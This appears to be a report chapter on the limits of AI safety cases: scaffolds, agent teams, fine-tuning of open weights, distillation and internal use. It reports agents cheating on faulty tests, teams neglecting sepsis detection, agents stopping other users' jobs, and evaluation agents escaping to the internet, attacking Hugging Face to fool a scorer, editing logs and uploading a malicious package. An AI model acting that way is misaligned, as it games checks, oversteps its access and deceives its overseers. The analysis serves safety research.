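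Some published gaps between scaffolds are also mistakes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs across models, scaffolds and benchmarks, and other papers quote large scaffold effects from its leaderboard. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traced one of these effects, on an airline-booking test, to a fault in the grading software. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error and disclosed it. Gaps can also arise by chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's result by four tasks out of 15, but repeating an identical run with another model moved that model's result by two.

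A new scaffold can change a model's score by almost nothing or by more than 20 points, and the developer can't tell which without testing it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. If one of the newly solved tasks is dangerous, a developer who checks only the overall score will miss it.

### Models that are safe separately

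Two models can be dangerous together even if the safety case for each is sound. Suppose the case for a powerful model rests on safeguards that block harmful requests, and the case for a weaker model without safeguards rests on its lack of dangerous capabilities. An attacker could get skilled help from the powerful model with the parts of a project that look harmless and use the weaker model for the rest, a combination that neither safety case covers.

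In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that combinations of models produced several kinds of harmful output at much higher rates than either model did alone. They concluded that testing models one by one is inadequate.

Later work has narrowed the problem. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that the strong model adds something only on hard tasks, because the weak one can already do the easy ones. A developer can therefore measure how much its model adds to the weaker models that attackers already have. Detection also looks feasible. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested 14 monitoring set-ups on harmful projects that had been split into innocent-looking requests. Given one harmful and one harmless series of requests, twelve of the set-ups rated the harmful one as more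 suspicious over 90% of the time. But a company's monitor normally covers only the requests sent to that company, and an attacker can spread a project across several companies.

The developer of a strong model can include today's weak models in the environment section of its safety case and in its tests. The developer of a weak model has a harder job, because the stronger model that would make it dangerous may not exist yet. If another company releases such a model, the weak model's inability argument could become much less convincing.

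### Agents that behave differently in groups

Tests on one agent can also mislead in a trustworthiness argument, which concerns what a model will do rather than what it can do. Developers do test groups of agents. Anthropic, for example, lists multi-agent orchestration among its capability tests for Claude Opus 5. But skill at working in a group doesn't show that an agent will behave well in one. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found over 12 tasks that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical rules less well.

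Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the reason. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the software to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients. At $4,000 for each treatment and $500 for each of the other 73, the average cost would be at least $1,445. The agents had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

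Srinivasan and colleagues had AI agents write software to detect sepsis. A single agent did the work in some runs, and a manager with eight programmers did it in others, all using the same model. Each arrangement was run about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The drop was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

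Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, or fix the problem when they noticed. Accounting for these three behaviours removed 84% of the difference. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most effective measures were putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and having the manager write a safety specification.

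The second task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, and this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference. A developer therefore can't test agents individually and subtract a fixed allowance for teamwork. An allowance taken from the news task would have been wrong by 56 points on the sepsis task. The study covers only Claude models, and its tasks have conflicting goals by design, so the gap sizes may not apply to ordinary work.

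In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study whether cheating spreads. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Their instructions told them not to cheat and to report a task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated to pass the faulty test. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

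Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it arrived before the cheat had been accepted, but when it arrived afterwards, 82% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

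These numbers weaken a trustworthiness argument based on solo tests. If 16 agents each cheated independently at the solo rate of 7%, the chance of at least one cheating would be 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. If an automatic check then accepted that cheat, most of the team might follow. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of others. A safety case should therefore include the contents of a shared record in its description of the configuration, along with the model and its tools.

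These results may not generalise far. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

In both studies, the agents worked for the same person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share scarce resources. Its 77 scenarios involved a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for software changes. For comparison, a single coordinating agent served all the users. Each request was within the models' abilities, so poor results would point to problems between the agents.

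With the computing budget, separate Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As groups grew from four users to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, in some scenarios for medical reasons. The agent that completed the order had been sent this request at least 94% of the time, but had it in view when ordering only 47% to 67% of the time.

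The coordinator had an advantage because it received every user's request directly. Better instructions also reversed the result at the clinic, raising the separate Opus 5 agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Still, the study exposes a hidden assumption in safety cases built on single-agent tests. Each user's case would treat the other users' agents as part of the environment and depend on those agents reading messages and leaving other people's work alone, which the user can't check by testing only their own agent.

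Identical agents can also fail together without communicating. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same traffic warning kept making the same choice even though it left them worse off, while people spread out more. The paper recommends testing whole populations of agents, because sensible individual decisions can produce a poor collective result.

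### Three ways to handle untested scaffolds

A developer that sells access to a model can't test every scaffold its customers will build. One response is to add a safety margin to the best test score to allow for better scaffolds, and to claim the model lacks a dangerous capability only if the total is still below the danger level. Of the three approaches, only this one addresses people who ignore the developer's rules.

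It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. A developer who measured a time horizon of 2 hours at AISI's smaller budget and doubled it for safety would have allowed for 4 hours, but the larger budget gave 14 hours. There may also be no budget at which performance naturally levels off. AISI found in its hacking tests that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes 10% of the exercises on 10 million tokens and gains 5 points with each doubling. A margin of 15 points then covers three doublings, which is enough for an attacker who uses 80 million tokens but not for one who uses 160 million.

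A more efficient scaffold also uses up the margin. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3 needed 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another. A saving like that would let the attacker in the invented example get the same result with 40 million tokens. The developer could choose a margin so large that no plausible scaffold would exceed it, but then it could rarely make an inability argument for a frontier model. A margin on a capability score also doesn't account for agents that behave worse in groups.

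Another option is to limit the claim to named scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* supports this when the assessment covers a particular model in a particular scaffold, rather than the model in general. This option suits a company that runs a coding assistant for its own staff and controls the software. But the claim doesn't cover unlisted scaffolds, including any that an attacker would choose. The list also goes out of date quickly, because new versions of agent scaffolds come out within weeks, as *Silent Instrument Errors* notes.

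*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, performed robustly across several scaffolds with different prompts and tools. This is useful evidence about scaffolds built for ordinary work, but much weaker evidence about a scaffold built to get the most harmful performance out of a model.

The remaining approach is to put conditions on customers. A contract might require them to use approved tools, cap the running time, and put one agent or person in charge of safety in any team. The findings on safety leads suggest what some of these conditions should be, and other industries have formal ways of writing such conditions for the parts they sell. Conditions can reduce accidents among customers who mean to comply, but they do little about those who don't. The developer may not be able to tell the two groups apart, because it sees the requests that reach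 its model but not the rest of the customer's software.

Even universal compliance would leave a gap when different customers' agents share a workspace. Paliskara and colleagues warn that such a workspace may not have a team lead, and a contract between a developer and one customer can't put one in charge of everybody else's agents. The workspace's owner may be better placed to act. In the group-order scenarios, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded when a check blocked agents from completing an order until they had read their messages, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them.

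## Fine-tuning access and models derived from open weights

Fine-tuning, unlike a new scaffold, changes a model's weights, so a customer can end up with a model the developer never tested. How much of the original safety case still applies depends mostly on who runs the model afterwards.

### Three levels of access

At the most restricted level, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests through an interface. The system boundary can then include every kind of safeguard: refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. The developer can also test and repair each layer separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a test, in which the nonprofit, which works on biological risks, received variants of an OpenAI model with different safeguards switched on. With the biological filters off, an early variant rarely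 refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused all of them. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in a backup layer, and OpenAI fixed it before release.

Fine-tuning through the developer's service is the middle level. Customers supply training data, and the developer hosts the modified model. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, sells such a service, Tinker. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that the provider can still monitor use, keep guardrails in place and withdraw access, but accepts that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than an ordinary interface does.

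The developer's filters and account bans stay inside the boundary at this level, but its refusal tests are now weak evidence, because the customer's training may have changed how the model responds. The change can be accidental. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, notes that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training. The developer could screen the data customers send, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem. It would be safer to repeat the refusal tests on each customer's model, or to write a safety case that doesn't depend on refusals.

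When users can download a model's weights, the developer no longer operates any of the safeguards. It can publish filters alongside the model, but users can switch them off. It also can't monitor how people use the model or ban anyone from using it.

| Access | Safeguards still inside the boundary | Evidence that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model behind an interface | Refusal training, filters, monitoring, account bans | Capability and refusal tests on that model; tests of the filters |
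| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Filters, monitoring, account bans, checks on training data | Filter tests, if testers repeat them on fine-tuned models; capability tests, if they included fine-tuning |
| Downloadable weights | Only what is in the weights, as far as it survives modification | Capability tests on versions that testers modified as an attacker would |

### Safe as released, or safe after the worst modification

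"Safe as released" is a claim about one set of weights. Testers can support it by running capability and refusal tests on the exact version that the public will download. A developer that publishes weights needs a much stronger claim, "safe under the worst feasible modification". Let M(B) be all the versions that someone with resources B could make from the released weights, C(*m*) the dangerous capability of version *m*, and T the level at which that capability becomes unacceptable. The claim is then that

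max C(*m*) < T, for every *m* in M(B)

An open-weight model can score very differently as released and after fine-tuning. OpenAI tested its model gpt-oss on a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score measured only its willingness to answer. After OpenAI fine-tuned it to comply and to be better at biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

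Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) use the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that in Meta's Llama-3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, larger models answered more questions about hazardous biology correctly. A developer that claims only that its model is safe as released relies more on the safeguards when the model has more of this knowledge.

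To support the stronger claim, testers have to fine-tune the model for harm, as an attacker would. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a requirement for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model, but concedes that how to do it rigorously is still unclear. Tse and colleagues describe the results as tighter upper bounds on what an attacker could extract. That seems too generous, because a failed attack, like a failed test with one scaffold, doesn't show that a better attempt would also fail. Stating the attacker's money, data, skill and time makes the claim more precise but doesn't remove this doubt.

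Considering only typical users isn't enough either. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might use an open-weight model into four groups, from ordinary users to teams with resources like the developer's. They point out that one capable team can publish an unsafe version, which ordinary users can then download. The restriction to novices in Clymer and colleagues' 2025 example therefore wouldn't work for open weights, because a novice can use a derivative that somebody else spent millions of dollars making.

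### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make as dangerous a version as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The researchers further trained a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. They produced one version that complied with harmful requests, one that specialised in biology and could browse the web, and one that specialised in hacking and had practised on 264 competition challenges.

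The assumed attacker is technically skilled, can gather specialist data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. The results were compared with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. A model weaker than o3 should therefore also be below that level.

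The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four other tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. But on most of the biology tests, an existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

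The version fine-tuned for hacking improved little and never beat o3. Without hints, no model completed any of the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level competition problems. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but not for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High capability in either field, and OpenAI released the weights.

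Wallace and colleagues simulated a rich attacker, but they used fairly small training sets and simple scaffolds, and did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The scaffolds matter most for the hacking result, because most of the model's failures there came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, which better scaffolds can reduce. The researchers also used 2025 methods, whereas people can go on modifying gpt-oss for as long as copies exist.

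The comparison with other open-weight models is biased in the opposite direction. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be harmful but tested the other models without fine-tuning them, so it underestimated their worst case and probably overstated how much gpt-oss adds to the risk.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. In July 2026, Thinking Machines reported that it had run a worst-case fine-tuning study of its open-weight model Inkling, alongside its own safety tests and tests by four outside organisations. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* still lists worst-case estimation as an open problem, and asks how far safeguards degrade as an attacker spends more time, data or effort.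 In the notation above, the question is how the maximum of C(*m*) grows with B.

### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

A developer could defend a worst-case claim more easily if the model had never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For some of them, software first removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A two-stage version, in which a small model reviewed the flagged documents, used less than 1% of the total training compute. *Deep Ignorance* measured the effect with questions about fairly harmless biology, as a proxy for knowledge of bioweapons.

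The filtered models had much less knowledge of this material and lost no measurable ability elsewhere. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the researchers' post-training defences did. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly weakened those defences but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

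The protection was much weaker when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and asked each one with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed facts about one subject, but the models could still read and reason about a text that supplied them. Adding a defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, stopped them from using the passages. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the passages.

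O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can look up the dangerous text, a person with the same search tool can find it too, so the model adds little. This is plausible when one passage answers the whole question. But a real project would involve finding many sources and working out how they fit together, which a model might do much better than a novice. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model ignorant of a field would also search it less well, as human novices do, but they know of no direct test in large models. Until there is one, a safety case that relies on filtering has to assume either that a search tool adds little or that the model doesn't have one, which the developer can't enforce once the weights are open.

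Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning costs an attacker little to overcome. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* at under $100, provided that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expected data to be the main obstacle, and noted that the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make. That cost is a real barrier for one person acting alone, but a weaker barrier to misuse overall, since only one group has to pay it before sharing the data or the finished model.

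Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on protein models, which learn from protein sequences rather than ordinary text. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. This harmed performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, but barely affected performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time. The cost rose with model size, so restoring much larger models might be more expensive, but a trend in small protein models is weak evidence about frontier language models.

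*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It found that removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents, became more effective with scale and was robust to adversarial fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible, because a defence can last far longer than other defences and still be easy to undo.

Readers also learn little from the word "filtered" about how much knowledge a model lacks. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction. Developers sometimes cite filtering as a reason that open release is safe, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). A safety case that makes this argument should report how much the filtering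 reduced the dangerous capability and how much it would cost to restore that capability.

### Why later tools count against the original case

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it can't recall the copies already downloaded.

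The developer of a hosted model can therefore enforce an expiry date on its safety case by switching the model off if the case isn't renewed. An expiry date doesn't stop anyone from using an open-weight model, so the set M(B) has to include modifications made with tools, data and training methods that don't exist on the day of release.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer shows that an attacker with $1 million cannot make its model dangerous, and that the cost of achieving any given result by fine-tuning then halves every year. After three years, $1 million buys what would have cost $8 million at release. The original tests were accurate, but they no longer show what an attacker with $1 million can do. The developer could have left a margin by testing with $8 million, but it could not have tested with a method that nobody had invented yet.

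An open release can also weaken the safety case for another company's closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious users may study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

Developers can learn a good deal by releasing a model in stages before they publish its weights. Z.AI, as Tse and colleagues describe, first had vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then gave wider access through an interface, and published the weights last. Such stages are most useful if one of them includes fine-tuning, because an interface to the fixed model reveals little about what people will do once they can change it. Unclear evidence favours waiting, because a developer can publish weights later but can't take them back. But waiting also denies defenders the use of the model. Thinking Machines argues for stages that move quickly enough for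 what defenders learn to remain relevant.

### Judging a release by the risk it adds

Many supporters of open release think the worst-case claim sets the wrong standard. They would judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and other tools. They argue that withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already available for download. Withholding it also gives up benefits such as independent scrutiny, safety research that needs access to the weights, and the ability to process private data without sending it to a company. Tse and colleagues apply this reasoning in their framework, where they call for the most intensive testing when an open model would surpass the best closed ones and much lighter measures when it is well behind.

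This standard changes the top-level claim to "releasing this model adds little risk", which can be true even when the total risk is already unacceptable. The argument also relies on other companies' models, which are part of the environment, and someone has to check that they are as capable and as easy to get as the case assumes. Open-weight models are a fairly clear baseline, but a hosted model is a more doubtful one because an attacker can't get its full capability if its safeguards work.

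The most serious objection is that small increases add up. For example, a capability might become dangerous at a score of 100 when the best open-weight model scores 80. If developers may release anything up to 5 points better than the current best, four releases can bring an open-weight model to 100 with every developer following the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem in their own approach and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, checking the fine-tuned versions against its High level as well as comparing them with other open-weight models.

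Using both tests seems right while every open-weight model is below the ceiling. It is harder to know what to do once one has crossed it. The marginal argument is then at its strongest, since one more developer holding back would change little, but no developer could honestly claim that the total risk is acceptable. One company's safety case can't resolve this, because the risk comes from all the released models together.

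### Who is responsible for a modified model in the EU

Guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, set out when a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's legal duties. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a modification meets this test if it used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. A substitute figure applies when the original compute is unknown.

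The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so most fine-tuning brings no provider duties. Modifiers who do become providers have duties only for the modification. These rules apply only to outside modifiers. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that if the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the result counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

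This spares a small company that adapts a model to its own documents from having to act like a frontier developer. But compute is a poor measure of danger. *Deep Ignorance* trained its models on 550 billion tokens, and its longest attack on them used 305 million. For the same model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the attack used about 0.06% of the original compute, or about 1/600 of the one-third threshold. Under the rule of thumb, someone who restored the dangerous knowledge this way would not become a provider. The broader test of significant change might still apply, but the Commission's summary presents the compute threshold as the deciding factor.

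A person who modifies a model below the threshold has no provider's duties for the derivative. The original developer has duties for its own model but may never learn that the derivative exists. Other laws may apply to particular uses. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards, and that hosting platforms struggle to identify and remove models that break the platforms' rules. Unless the original safety case covers the worst feasible modification, probably no safety case covers these models.

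### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Tse and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both list it among the ways of modifying an open-weight model. On a strict definition, though, the student is not a derivative of the teacher, because nobody altered the teacher's weights. The distinction can be awkward to apply, as with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models on outputs from DeepSeek's own R1. The resulting model's weights derive from Llama, but much of its skill comes from R1. Wallace and colleagues cite an "uncensored" version, which involves a third party besides Meta and DeepSeek. The EU's compute test measures how much someone changed an existing model, so it would presumably treat Llama as the original and ignore R1.

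Distillation can also transfer capability from a model whose weights were never released, since anyone with ordinary access can collect its answers and train a student model on them. If the filters work, the student won't see the most dangerous answers, but it can still learn general skills, and it runs without the teacher's filters, monitoring or account bans. A safeguard argument for the teacher therefore does not cover the student. The developer could bring part of this route inside the system boundary by limiting and monitoring bulk collection of answers, but would then have to show that those limits work.

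How much a student model learns from its teacher varies. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on successful hacking solutions from an internal precursor to o3, the model's results did not improve. Distillation can even remove abilities. O'Brien and colleagues describe earlier work by Lee and others that used distillation with filtered data to suppress unwanted capabilities in models of up to 500 million parameters. Developers can't assume that a student will inherit either its teacher's dangerous capabilities or its good behaviour, so the student needs its own tests. The teacher's developer may be unable to run them.

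## Use before and outside public release: staff, contractors, training and tests

A model starts acting on real systems well before release. Developers train it, testers have it attempt attacks and staff use it for work, often with fewer safeguards and more access than any customer gets. A safety case tied to public release covers none of this. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that several practices for managing them have fallen behind.

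The usual definitions encourage the focus on release. Even Feakins and colleagues, who want safety cases to cover training too, define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. Buhl and colleagues separate "development", which includes training, from "deployment", which means releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. Staff use fits their definition of deployment, but they say in a footnote that they "primarily had in mind internal deployment" (presumably a slip for "external") and that safety cases may also inform decisions about internal deployment.

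Long (2026) warns in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that a system boundary that is too small leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, while one that is too big makes the designer answer for risks nobody at the company can control. Too big a boundary is a small danger for training and staff use, because the developer owns the model and the machines and employs most of the people, but it is a more serious one for contractors and outside testers.

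### What a model can reach before release

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages. The company holds a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. An article on a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the stages in detail:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
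|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI trains and tests it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure | Training to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers use it for their own purposes | Training to behave as intended, filters and investigation of suspicious accounts |

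OpenAI gives three reasons for its stricter controls on research. The models haven't finished their safety training or reviews. Researchers sometimes run them in much larger groups than customers do, as when OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A model in training also takes a huge number of actions that no person looks at individually.

Internal deployment removes the isolation, and some bad behaviour appears only then. OpenAI took several cases from internal use in which a model had taken misaligned actions and replayed them with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of those, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to other live machines. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines.

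The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use, at least for the kinds of misalignment that the company already knows about or that appear only in particular contexts. If that is right, most of the risk from these kinds of misalignment comes from internal use, which a safety case for the public product does not cover.

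Anthropic's August report covers Model 2, an internal model that the company has no plans to release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. If safety cases were required only for public release, Anthropic would not have to write one for Model 2.

### Anthropic's contractors

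Outside workers use Anthropic's models through what the company calls human feedback platforms, where they hold conversations and rate answers. In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers, filters that block help with making biological weapons. The classifiers did not run on any traffic through the feedback platforms until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the August *Risk Report*.

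A software setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging for about 50,000 people. They generated around 133 million exchanges, and the vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Because the logging was off, anyone looking for a suspicious conversation later would have had to go back to the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors vetted the workers, and many could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. The company thinks that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. A red-teaming job, in which workers deliberately try to get harmful answers, would have been enough.

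After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts picked at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

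This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors, provided that Sonnet 5 missed little. It is weaker evidence about the red-teamers, because an impostor among them would have asked the same sort of questions as the others, and staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If ten of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about 43% of the time.

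In the first edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk as very low. It had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August, Anthropic raised the February rating from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) explains that the change concerns chemical and biological weapons of known kinds. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about.

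The failed assumption seems to have been that anyone using an internal setting was an insider whom Anthropic had vetted. The contractors had internal settings but had not been vetted as insiders were. A safeguard argument about only the public product could have been sound throughout, because that product's traffic did pass through the classifiers. The February report had a broader scope, so its readers had less reason to suspect that it left out 50,000 people.

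Contractors also caused a second incident on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors got no model weights or customer data. A safety case has to consider the models people can reach as well as those the company has given them, because a list of each contractor's assigned models would have left out Mythos Preview.

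An author might therefore define "internal deployment" by who employs the users, which network they work on, which settings they have, or whether the work is for the company's own benefit. At Anthropic, contractors were internal by their settings and work but not by their employment. The number of people can also be unclear, as in Google DeepMind's case, which left the term undefined. It would be safer to avoid the label and state who can use the model, who vetted them, which safeguards are on and what the model can reach.

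### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI got onto the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. 日本時事新聞 reports that the main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had treated the agents as cut off from the internet and from one another, but neither separation held.

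OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the Hugging Face attack for six days. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) describes their 91-page report. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool an automated scorer, which they expected to check how they had got their test answers. The scorer made no such check. Newton had previously believed that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but they had already worked out how to produce them. A safety case that protected only the answer key would not have covered attacks meant to fool the scorer.

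The agents also falsified records of what they had done and repeatedly tried to edit the logs, mostly without success. If a safety case uses transcripts as evidence, the logging system therefore has to be inside the system boundary, and the author has to show that the model can't alter it. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol to help them read thousands of pages of transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

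OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and it later found a fourth, from January. Anthropic says all four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

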